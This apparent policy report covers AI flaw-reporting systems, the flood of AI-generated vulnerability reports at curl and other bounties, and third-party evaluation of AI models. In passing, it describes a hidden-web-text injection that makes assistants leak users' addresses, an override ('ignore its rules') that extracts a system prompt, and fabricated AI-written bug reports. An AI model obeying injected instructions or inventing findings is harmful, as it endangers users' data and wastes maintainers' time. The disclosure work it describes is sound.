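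*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as repeatedly asking who else to tell until there is nobody left. Someone who finds a flaw shared by multiple AI systems mostly has to work out alone whom to tell.

### Seven forms for one flaw

Suppose a finder discovers that text hidden on a web page can make AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI send a user's saved addresses to a stranger. The finder wants to tell all three companies, and also CERT/CC in case other products have the same flaw. Three more organisations keep records of AI failures: the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database, and MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI in a collection called ATLAS.

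Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including one for each of these seven destinations:

| Form | Compulsory fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| OpenAI (security) | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
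| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |

The researchers looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed. Together, the seven forms had 58 or 59 compulsory fields and up to 159 fields in total. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

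The survey found five problems with the current systems, and the finder would face most of them. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even more had not heard of CERT/CC or MITRE. It is also hard to learn what will happen to a report. Of the 12 systems, only three allow anonymity, nine have a route to publication, and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations.

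The finder then has to work out which forms accept reports of the flaw. Google's programme, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three. The databases also categorise harms differently, so an answer written for one form may not fit the next.

Even a completed form may lack information the recipient needs. Most forms have a field for the model's name but none for its version or the product the finder used to access it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said this information was critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

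The other two problems are the lack of sharing between developers and the lack of guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess.

### One report for several recipients

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a process for disclosing AI flaws, including those that aren't security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues later designed FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) so that a finder could write one report and send it to everyone who needs it. Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, universities, coordinators and bug bounty platforms.

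The form has eight steps. It uses the answers to its opening questions, about past harm and possible misuse, to sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, and to choose which questions appear later. The person who found the address leak would have to explain how an attack works, but someone reporting a false eviction deadline would not be asked about this.

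Only six fields are compulsory, although a detailed report can have up to 30. A finder who does not know which model a product uses can choose "unknown". The consultation also led to a field for "policy violations" being renamed "potential policy violations", because the old label seemed to make finders admit to wrongdoing. The form now has separate ratings for harm to an individual and harm to society, since a chatbot's flattery may do little damage to one user but a great deal across millions.

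FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable report in which each answer has a standard label. A recipient's software can then pick out the affected system or the severity without anyone retyping it, and FLARE-AI can convert the report to the format CERT/CC uses. Finders can download the report and send it themselves, or select recipients from a list. FLARE-AI suggests some recipients based on the systems named in the report. By default, it does not keep a copy.

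Early classification saves time, but people may classify the same flaw differently. The paper's sample report describes an attack that copied part of OpenAI's models through the company's API. A researcher discovered it by testing, yet the sample marks it as having already caused real-world harm. This classification is defensible if the loss of trade secrets counts as harm, but another finder might have called it a vulnerability and received different questions.

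### Whether FLARE-AI works yet

FLARE-AI opened as a public demonstration on 1 July 2026. At launch it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it produced the report and a list of where to send it. The finder of the address leak would therefore not have to write seven separate reports but might still have to send several copies.

There is little evidence that FLARE-AI helps. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing options led to improvements. But the team has not measured whether FLARE-AI brings in more reports or helps recipients check them faster. The experts the team consulted all came from organisations that already work on such problems, so it is unclear whether people with no technical training can complete the form. The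 launch announcement did not include the number of users.

Rumman Chowdhury, who helped run the 2023 DEF CON event, told Knight that a reporting scheme needs credible and authoritative organisations behind it. The U.S. Congress could provide some of that backing through the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill introduced in June that would direct the standards agency NIST to set up voluntary reporting of AI flaws. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill.

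The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), a proposed replacement text, provides for a national database of AI flaws. NIST would have to consider whether the database could exchange machine-readable reports with existing systems. The text's definition of a flaw does not require malicious intent, so the database could include reports of false legal advice. But reporting would be voluntary, and the text would not require developers to pass reports on to their competitors.

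Organisations continue to open separate reporting channels. Digital Rights Watch's *AI Harms Register* (2026), for example, collects reports from Australians through its own form. A common format would be more useful than trying to close such forms, because people may trust a local campaign group more than a developer or a government agency.

### What four recipients do with a report

CERT/CC is the best choice for a flaw that may affect companies the finder has not identified. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC's experts review the report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their products. They can also assign a CVE number and publish a vulnerability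 note.

In January 2026, CERT/CC's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* warned that users of an AI personal assistant could reach internal system data through the assistant's tools. Such notes suit flaws that cross a clear security boundary, but they can be imprecise about which products are affected. The machine-readable version of a note by Cullen warns that it mainly identifies affected vendors, not specific products, so a customer may have to ask the vendor whether a particular version of an assistant is safe.

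Through ATLAS, MITRE collects incidents of attacks on AI systems and uses them to study attackers' methods and possible defences. It also helps run the CVE catalogue and handles disputes over its entries. The catalogue already includes many AI products. Expel, a security company, analysed more than 1,250 AI-related entries from 50 vendors and reported evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. One entry reproduced by CIRCL concerns a chat assistant that reveals its hidden instructions when a user tells it to ignore its rules.

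According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026), Chris Gibson wants AI companies to join the organisations that issue CVE numbers. Gibson heads FIRST, an international association of security response teams. His proposal could speed up cataloguing, but a company that does not regard jailbreaks as vulnerabilities would probably not number them, so finders would still need somewhere else to report them.

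The AI Incident Database mainly records harm that has become public. Its editors collect news stories and combine those about the same event into one entry. Daniel Atherton, an editor, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. The database can help people notice recurring kinds of harm. But the survey found that it had no process for passing reports to affected companies, so a finder who wants an unpublished flaw fixed would do better to report it elsewhere first.

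AVID classifies reports by the strength of their evidence. An "issue" rests on one or a few examples, and an "advisory" on several incidents. A "measurement" includes data and a numerical result, and becomes a "detection" if the result crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test. This distinction suits AI well, because a pharmacy's chatbot recommending a dangerous dose once is a different kind of evidence from it doing so in six of 200 trials. However, AVID's current release contains reports but no new vulnerability records, and the first two entries on its 2026 list are CVE vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025.

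Someone also has to check whether the flaw is fixed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that testing is only for show unless organisations track each finding, fix it and verify the fix. FLARE-AI cannot easily track fixes because it does not keep the reports. CERT/CC could do so for the cases it accepts, but a report of biased hiring advice may have no coordinator.

### Short forms and long forms

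Finders told the FLARE-AI team that long forms would discourage them, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and send it to the right staff. The team did not measure either effect.

Suppose 100 people notice flaws in a chatbot. With a short form, 80 send reports, and staff spend an hour on each, mostly chasing missing details. With a long form, only 40 send reports, but staff spend just 15 minutes on each. A company with 20 staff hours could handle 20 reports from the short form or all 40 from the long one. A company with 80 hours would do better with the short form, because it could handle all 80 reports.

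The long form may also discourage people from reporting the kinds of failure that developers are already least likely to hear about. A professional hoping for a bounty will probably finish the form, but a tenant who has received false legal advice may give up.

Good design can avoid much of this trade-off. OpenAI's security form covers 11 kinds of information with seven fields, while its form for reporting content covers only eight kinds with 12 to 15 fields. FLARE-AI covers 22 kinds with at most 30 fields, and the MITRE form covers 19 kinds with 53 fields.

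A company could shorten its form further by filling in what it already knows. A button inside the chatbot could, with the user's consent, attach the conversation, the model version and the settings. The user would then only have to explain what went wrong. Developers in the consultation asked for something similar, a direct link to the session where the flaw occurred.

A short form works best if the recipient can ask questions later, because a developer may need to know how many trials the finder ran or which settings they used. Asking is difficult when the report is anonymous. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional but encourages finders to give them. A coordinator that knew the finder's identity could pass on the developer's questions without revealing who the finder is, which would be especially useful for finders who fear losing their accounts.

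### How many people to tell before a fix

As with reports of software vulnerabilities, each extra recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 11% with twelve.

If all twelve organizations sell affected assistants, telling only five would reduce the risk of a leak by about six percentage points but leave the other seven companies' customers exposed. If the other seven only keep databases, they can wait until publication to receive the report. FLARE-AI's designers intend developers to receive full technical details and incident databases to receive only public information. But the tool can preselect databases as well as developers, so finders should check the list of recipients before sending a report.

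Leaks have become more dangerous because attackers now work faster. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that a demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two to appear, and criminals took another month or two to add it to their ready-made tools. This process now takes hours or days. When flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, became public in October 2026, some operators took their sites offline because they did not think they could install the fix in time, according to The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*.

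Faster attacks are a better reason to shorten the period of secrecy than to leave out companies that need to make a fix, because a company that first hears of a flaw on publication day has only hours to respond.

Companies affected by the same flaw may not agree on a date for disclosing it. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists conflicting disclosure policies and overlooked affected companies among the things that go wrong. FIRST wrote separate guidelines for flaws that involve many parties because the ISO standards mainly deal with one finder and one vendor. PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms* reports that the FIRST guidelines encourage a period of secrecy but do not recommend a fixed deadline.

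In the address leak case, Anthropic might have a fix within a week while Google asks for 90 days and OpenAI does not reply. The finder could propose a single publication date about 45 days away, and change it to an earlier one if attacks begin. Companies that run their assistants on their own servers can often change a filter without waiting for customers to install anything, so 45 days should usually be enough for a temporary defence.

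Many other companies may have built products on the same models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, asks how long the waiting period should be when a flaw affects every customer of an API. Thousands of companies could not keep the flaw secret for long. The model's developer should first make whatever repair it can on its own servers, then tell all its customers at the same time what they still need to change. Customers that handle medical records or run essential services may need to hear earlier.

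The US government faces a similar problem with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse it opened in July 2026 to collect, check and help fix vulnerabilities. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it was already taking in vulnerabilities while officials were still building a way to distribute them without leaking them. The executive order in the Federal Register (2026) makes the clearinghouse responsible for software vulnerabilities, so it might accept the address leak but has no clear role for biased hiring advice.

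## When reports outnumber the people who can check them

Someone still has to check a report after it reaches the right company. With AI tools, a finder can produce a long, detailed vulnerability report from a prompt or two, but an engineer may need hours to find out whether it is true. Software projects already face this problem, and anyone who invites the public to test AI systems should expect it too.

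### What one confirmed flaw costs

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the work of its seven-member security team in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Each report took up three or four people, for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is between 1.5 and 12 hours of labour, so two hours a report is a low estimate.

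If a report takes t hours to check and a share v of reports is valid, finding each confirmed flaw takes t/v hours of checking. At two hours a report, that is about 13 hours when 15% are valid and 40 hours when 5% are. The table applies this to a project that starts with 100 reports a year. Apart from the second row, it roughly follows what happened at curl between 2024 and 2026.

| | Reports | Valid | Hours of checking | Confirmed flaws | Hours per confirmed flaw |
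|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 15% | 200 | 15 | 13 |
| Valid share falls | 100 | 5% | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| Volume also doubles | 200 | 5% | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Valid share recovers, volume doubles again | 400 | 15% | 800 | 60 | 13 |

In the last row, each confirmed flaw takes no more checking than it did at the start, but the team has four times as much checking to do overall and 60 flaws to fix instead of 15. Better reports reduce the checking needed to confirm each flaw, but they don't reduce the team's total work.

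Producing the reports costs very little compared with reviewing them. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

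### curl: from bad reports to too many good ones

curl's bug bounty opened in 2019 and had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities by July 2025. Until then it had worked well. More than 15% of reports used to turn out to be vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% while the number of reports doubled, Stenberg told Computer Weekly for *Vulnerability reports*. Some reports were pure invention. One that Stenberg uses as an example described a crash that did not happen, in a function that did not exist, with made-up output from a debugging tool. When he asked reporters follow-up questions, some pasted them into an AI and sent back its answer.

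In January 2026, curl received seven reports in 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. Stenberg closed the bounty at the end of the month.

The reports then got much better. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, 15–16% of reports were again turning out to be vulnerabilities, although almost all of them now involved AI. In *New problem*, he told Elektroniktidningen that better tools were the main reason, and other open-source maintainers confirmed the trend.

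But the reports kept coming faster. In May, curl was receiving them at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). He was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026 that about ten reports had arrived each day for several days that month. At two hours each, ten reports take about 20 hours to check, and most of the other team members do not work on curl full time.

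Vulnerability reports can be useful even when few of them are confirmed as vulnerabilities. In November, Anthropic scanned curl's code at the project's request and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts: five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. By curl's usual measure, 11% of the reports were valid, but 91% identified something worth fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were good but far too often classified bugs as vulnerabilities.

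### Google, Intel and the Internet Bug Bounty

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google attributed the decision to a significant rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the software. Google said it would provide an update in the first quarter of 2027.

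This looks inconsistent with Stenberg's statement in *ignore the slop* (2026) that worthless reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Part of the difference may be that Google was still paying for reports and curl was not. But "not valid" could also include real bugs that are not vulnerabilities, which made up most of what Anthropic sent to curl. Google's statement does not separate those from made-up bugs, so it is good evidence of overload but weak evidence about how bad the reports were.

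Intel suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 for a flaw and opened a reporting programme without rewards. Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* suggested that a flood of AI reports might be the cause, but Intel gave no reason. Intel could now receive fewer vulnerability reports. In 2020, 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities it addressed had come through the bounty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*.

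HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty in March. The programme had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012 for flaws in software that much of the internet relies on. In a statement reproduced in Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*, HackerOne did not complain about invalid reports but said that AI had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them.

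### Whether repair is becoming the tighter limit

Microsoft fixed 83 vulnerabilities in March 2026, 974 in September and 1,411 in October, according to a monthly table in IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026). Other counts differ slightly because they include different products. Microsoft says AI helped find and fix the flaws. A rich company can evidently increase its monthly fixes more than tenfold within a few months.

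Microsoft's customers cannot install fixes as quickly as the company releases them. Large organisations have to test Windows updates first, because an update can break other software. In Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* (2026), a security manager describes teams installing patches at night and on weekends. Microsoft has shifted much of the work to its customers, who have no say in how many fixes it releases.

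At curl, checking reports still takes longer than fixing the problems. Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. Even so, 11 of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's scan were still open 13 days after the results arrived. Some of the patches Anthropic suggested were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security says writing and verifying patches is harder to automate than finding flaws.

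If triage speeds up and nothing else does, repair will become the bottleneck. If checkers confirm ten problems a week and engineers can fix eight, the backlog of unfixed problems grows by about 100 a year, and faster checking makes it grow faster. Some projects will respond by maintaining less code. Linux dropped support for some older network drivers because of false AI-generated bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop*.

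Not every flaw needs urgent repair. By November 2026, companies and cataloguers had given CVE numbers to about 95,000 vulnerabilities that year, while CISA had added only 217 to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). That list misses attacks nobody has noticed, but the gap is so large that most of the new vulnerabilities are probably of little use to attackers. Someone still has to read each report to find out whether it describes one of the few that matter.

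### Why AI flaws take longer to check

Figures for AI developers are scarce. HackerOne says that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities have risen by 210%, but workload can't be estimated from that without a starting number. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in three years. If 15% of its reports were valid, the company received about 2,700, or two to three a day; at 5%, it received about 8,200, or seven to eight a day. Complaints about its models' outputs would add to that.

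Each of those complaints can take longer to check than a software vulnerability. An engineer can often confirm a crash by running the finder's demonstration once. Checking a report that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose 3% of the time may take 200 trials, and reading 200 answers at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. At that rate, finding one valid report would take about 44 hours of checking if 15% of reports were valid, and 133 hours if 5% were. A program can do most of the reading when the failure is easy to recognise, such as one patient's record appearing in another patient's chat, but it's much less reliable when the answer is legal advice.

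Severity is hard to agree on even in software. Anthropic rated one of its 45 findings as medium and the rest as low. The curl team, which has written guidelines and years of past decisions to compare with, lowered the medium rating and decided that 40 of the findings were not vulnerabilities. Developers of AI systems have less to rely on, since they disagree even about whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw.

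Duplicates are already a serious burden. Several people run the same tools on the same code, so curl can receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has called duplicate AI reports to its security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Two reports of the same software flaw usually lead to the same few lines of code, even if they are worded differently, and one patch fixes both. But if fifty prompts make a pharmacy's chatbot recommend the wrong dose, the failures may have one cause or a dozen, and often the developer can find out only by trying a fix and running all fifty again.

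The system may also change before anyone checks the report. Suppose a finder reports the dangerous dose on Monday, the developer updates a filter on Wednesday, and an engineer starts checking the report on Friday. If the engineer gets 200 safe answers, the update may have fixed the problem or moved it to other wordings, or the report may have been wrong. A developer that kept Monday's version can test that version too, but an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC would have to ask the developer for it.

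To catch fabrications, an AI developer that runs its chatbot on its own servers can, with the user's consent, check a report against the original conversation. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) describes people submitting AI-generated screenshots of an interface that did not exist, and a chatbot conversation is just as easy to fake. With the original available, inventions like the one sent to curl should take minutes to reject, and most of the time will go to real failures of uncertain importance.

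### Changing who gets paid

Ending rewards is the simplest response, but curl's experience gives it only modest support. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) found no sign that the number of reports fell after payments stopped. Their quality improved within weeks, but other projects saw the same improvement at about the same time. Stenberg had warned in 2025 that money might not be the main cause of bad reports, because many of the people who sent them believed they were helping.

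Eliminating rewards also drives away professionals, who concentrate on projects that pay. In AI testing, it would favour people with a university or company salary over an independent tester who spends a week measuring how often a product fails. Michael Daniel, now head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, suggests reducing rewards instead. But a smaller reward deters people whose time is expensive before it deters people who leave the work to AI, and Moussouris points out that any payment can be enough to make cheap AI labour worthwhile.

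Google's Patch Rewards Program, which remains open, is a more promising route. It pays for security improvements to the company's open-source projects. Outsiders cannot repair a closed AI model, but its developer could pay them for a good set of test questions to rerun after every update.

Another idea is to require a deposit that finders get back if their report is valid. Suppose the reward is R, the chance that a report is valid is v, and writing it takes no effort. Sending the report stops being profitable once the deposit exceeds vR/(1 − v). With a $1,000 reward, a $53 deposit would deter someone whose reports are valid one time in twenty. A careful finder whose reports are valid half the time would still make more than $470 per report on average.

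Those numbers depend on a reward. A tenant who reports a false eviction deadline has nothing to win and may lose a $53 deposit if the company disagrees. Deposits would also exclude people who need to stay anonymous or cannot pay online, and the company that keeps the money would decide which reports are valid. Stenberg considered requiring a deposit but thought it hostile for an open project. If a developer uses deposits at all, they should apply only to reports that claim a bounty.

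### Screening the finders

HackerOne lowers a finder's reputation score after a bad report, but Stenberg found this useless against newcomers, who can open another account the following week. Bans failed for the same reason. According to LWN, he also asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

Requiring a good record before anyone may report would be harder to evade, because a new account would have no record. It would also exclude every first-time finder, including nurses and lawyers who know things a developer doesn't. Limiting how many reports each person can have open at once would be gentler. curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they used AI. A similar rule for reports could start newcomers with one and raise the limit as their reports proved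 useful. People could still evade the limit by using several accounts, but an honest newcomer would only have to wait before sending another report.

### Screening the reports

Requiring a test that the recipient can run removes some bad reports, but fewer than it used to, because AI tools now produce demonstrations as easily as text. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated demonstrations and 5.14% of others. A demonstration can also work without showing that the behavior matters, so the curl project could accept that most of Anthropic's findings were real and still reject them as vulnerabilities.

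If reports of AI flaws had to include a test, reporters would have to submit the exact prompts, the number of trials and all the answers. That is a fair condition for a bounty. Requiring it for every report would exclude people who saw a failure once and can't pay for 200 more attempts. The requirement must never apply to images that are illegal to possess.

Automated triage can save the most time. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 50 of them are valid, and each takes two hours to check. A filter that keeps 90% of the valid reports and discards 90% of the rest would pass 45 valid reports and 95 invalid ones, but would wrongly discard five valid ones. People would then spend 280 hours checking instead of 2,000, or about six hours per confirmed flaw.

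Those five would probably not be a random selection, because a program trained on past decisions tends to recognise familiar kinds of flaw in familiar wording. It is most likely to discard a report written in Khmer or one describing a failure nobody had thought of. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) notes that human reviewers judge subtle cases inconsistently, and the program would copy their mistakes. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that their own AI analysis was too easily swayed by the material it was reading, and a confident report might sway the filter in the same way. Developers should therefore use the filter to decide which reports people read first, and let any finder whose report it rejects request one human review.

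### Sharing the work

Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled minor vulnerabilities in public and kept only severe ones private. More than 90% of recent submissions have been minor. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that each report will need as much work as before and that attackers will get slightly more time to exploit the flaws. But anyone can now help assess a report or improve the fix. Secrecy is also less useful than it was. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, argues that hiding a flaw is pointless when someone else with the same tools can publish it the next day.

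This would suit many AI flaws even better, because knowing that a model gives the wrong eviction deadline does not help an attacker. On a public list, lawyers could confirm the error, other tenants could add their own results, and later finders could see that somebody had already reported it. The developer could then reserve its private channel, and most of its engineers' time, for data leaks and dangerous jailbreaks.

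Those still need paid checkers. HackerOne says most of its customers rely on its staff and software to sort reports before their own engineers see them. HackerOne has reason to recommend this service because it sells it, but the idea is sound and excludes fewer finders than the other remedies. It would be especially useful if AI developers shared the staff. If ten people each report the same jailbreak to five companies, the companies may check 50 reports separately, while a joint team could recognise that the reports describe one attack and test it on all five systems. The team would have to protect information about unpublished flaws in several competitors' systems, so a leak could do more damage.

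Shared outside staff can reproduce a failure and remove duplicates, but only people who know the product well can judge some reports or write the fix. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen for *Nödrop* that his security team is hard to enlarge because the work is confidential and requires an unusual set of advanced skills.

Stenberg most wants companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers. The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 and continued to support only its paying customers. Stenberg wrote afterwards in *What the bliss taught us* that the break did the maintainers a lot of good but brought in no new support contracts. Voluntary payments from users are therefore unlikely to support a shared triage team. AI developers could pay for one from their revenue, since the reports would be about products they sell.

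## Proposals for who should run public evaluation

A company that receives a valid report can still choose not to fix the flaw. Proposals for who should run public evaluation therefore have to specify both who does the testing and who can demand a response from the company.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

The main evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as hazards under developers' own safety frameworks, which describe the dangers developers test for and how they will respond.

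The researchers judged that 179 of the 211 findings involved significant risk, using criteria they had set beforehand. In 154 of those cases (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had made public and explicitly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but took binding action in only one case.

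Companies may have acted on more than 14% of serious findings, because a company that quietly added a filter, or announced one without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some fixes that developers made after government tests and before release may never have become public. The 14% could also be too high, because a company can announce a fix that doesn't work. Casper has co-written proposals for deeper access and for audits, so the study comes from a supporter of stronger oversight.

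The study's 211 cases probably leave out most everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving tenants the wrong eviction deadline, because the frameworks described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* focus on dangers like biological weapons and cyberattacks.

People who read about a serious risk in a company's model usually cannot find out what the company did about it. Companies could solve much of this problem with little effort by publishing a list of findings from outside the company, with their response to each.

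### Voluntary agreements with developers

Developers currently choose most of their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, argues that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because a company's staff know its systems best.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three roles for outsiders. They can check the developer's tests, for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. They can also test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff the developer lacks.

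Under this approach, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how much the assessors examine. The Forum suggests that a limited check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. This saves scarce experts for riskier models, but the developer's own tests determine how far the model is from the threshold. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer will also ask for less outside scrutiny.

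OpenAI's May 2026 guidance on methods, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, recommends that evaluators state what claim a test supports, what tools and computing budget the model had, and what might have distorted the score. This is good advice for any evaluator, but the guidance does not cover who should choose the evaluator or what the company should do after a bad result.

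Voluntary agreements have given evaluators their deepest access so far, including the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers pay for the evaluations, or donors do when an evaluator such as METR refuses developers' fees. The main weakness of these agreements is that a developer can narrow them or decline to renew them.

### Professional auditors and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want a profession of private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, that would check developers' claims against confidential evidence. For example, an auditor might check a developer's claim that its monitoring system catches AI agents that misbehave. Each audit would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in the conclusion.

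- AAL-1: The auditor examines the particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best existing practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for leading developers.
- AAL-2: The auditor sees more confidential material, takes less of it on trust, and considers risks across the company, such as whether staff respond to the system's alerts. This is the near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.
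- AAL-3: The auditor makes fewer assumptions still and covers the full range of relevant systems and procedures.
- AAL-4: The auditor can rule out serious deception, such as a group of unmonitored agents that the company has hidden.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and the proposal calls for research and trials to make them so. The embedded assessments that began in March 2026 have some features of AAL-2, but each covers only part of a company.

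Auditors would have no legal right to enter a company. Brundage and colleagues hope that government buyers and insurers will create demand for audits. They also want a body that oversees the auditors, approves standards and can withdraw accreditation. An audit's conclusions would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

Developers would probably pay for the audits at first, and the public might see only a summary or a redacted report. The proposal's greatest weakness is that most developers would start at AAL-1, where the auditor still depends heavily on what the company says. Several authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

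### Licensed verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an evaluator that a public authority has approved. The nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for IVOs, and California passed a law on them, SB 813, in September 2026 (text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 and to set procedures for suspending IVOs that are incompetent or have conflicts of interest. Companies can pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five IVOs.

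In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) support independent verification organizations (IVOs) but object that lawmakers have concentrated on catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models. They want IVOs to examine products in use as well. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, for example, and only the screening might need independent verification. An approval would cover one version of a product in one setting, so approval of a pharmacy's chatbot would not extend to a hospital's use of the same model.

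Their plan deals with companies that withhold evidence. Before testing, the IVO would record what evidence it needed, and a public oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. An arbitrator would settle disputes with binding decisions. If the company never supplied the evidence, the IVO could publish a finding of insufficient evidence, so a company could not pass by withholding records.

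Companies would have to document how they responded to a finding. The IVO would then retest the product and check that the fix had not caused new problems. The public would get a standard statement of the result, the conditions of the test and its limits. This would fill much of the gap in the Belfer study.

Organisations that buy AI products also need help getting evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a Michigan unemployment agency that relied on an outside developer for data about its own algorithm. The agency could not give state auditors complete and timely data, which delayed their work. An employer using a hiring tool could face the same problem unless the law requires the tool's developer to cooperate.

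Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund so that companies do not pay their evaluators directly. SB 813 has no such fund. Competition for customers is the weakest point of its design, because a lenient IVO may attract more business than a strict one and the state may take years to notice. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since they work for organisations that carry out or promote independent evaluation.

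### Government institutes

Government evaluators don't depend on developers for business, and officials can share classified knowledge with them. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply model versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

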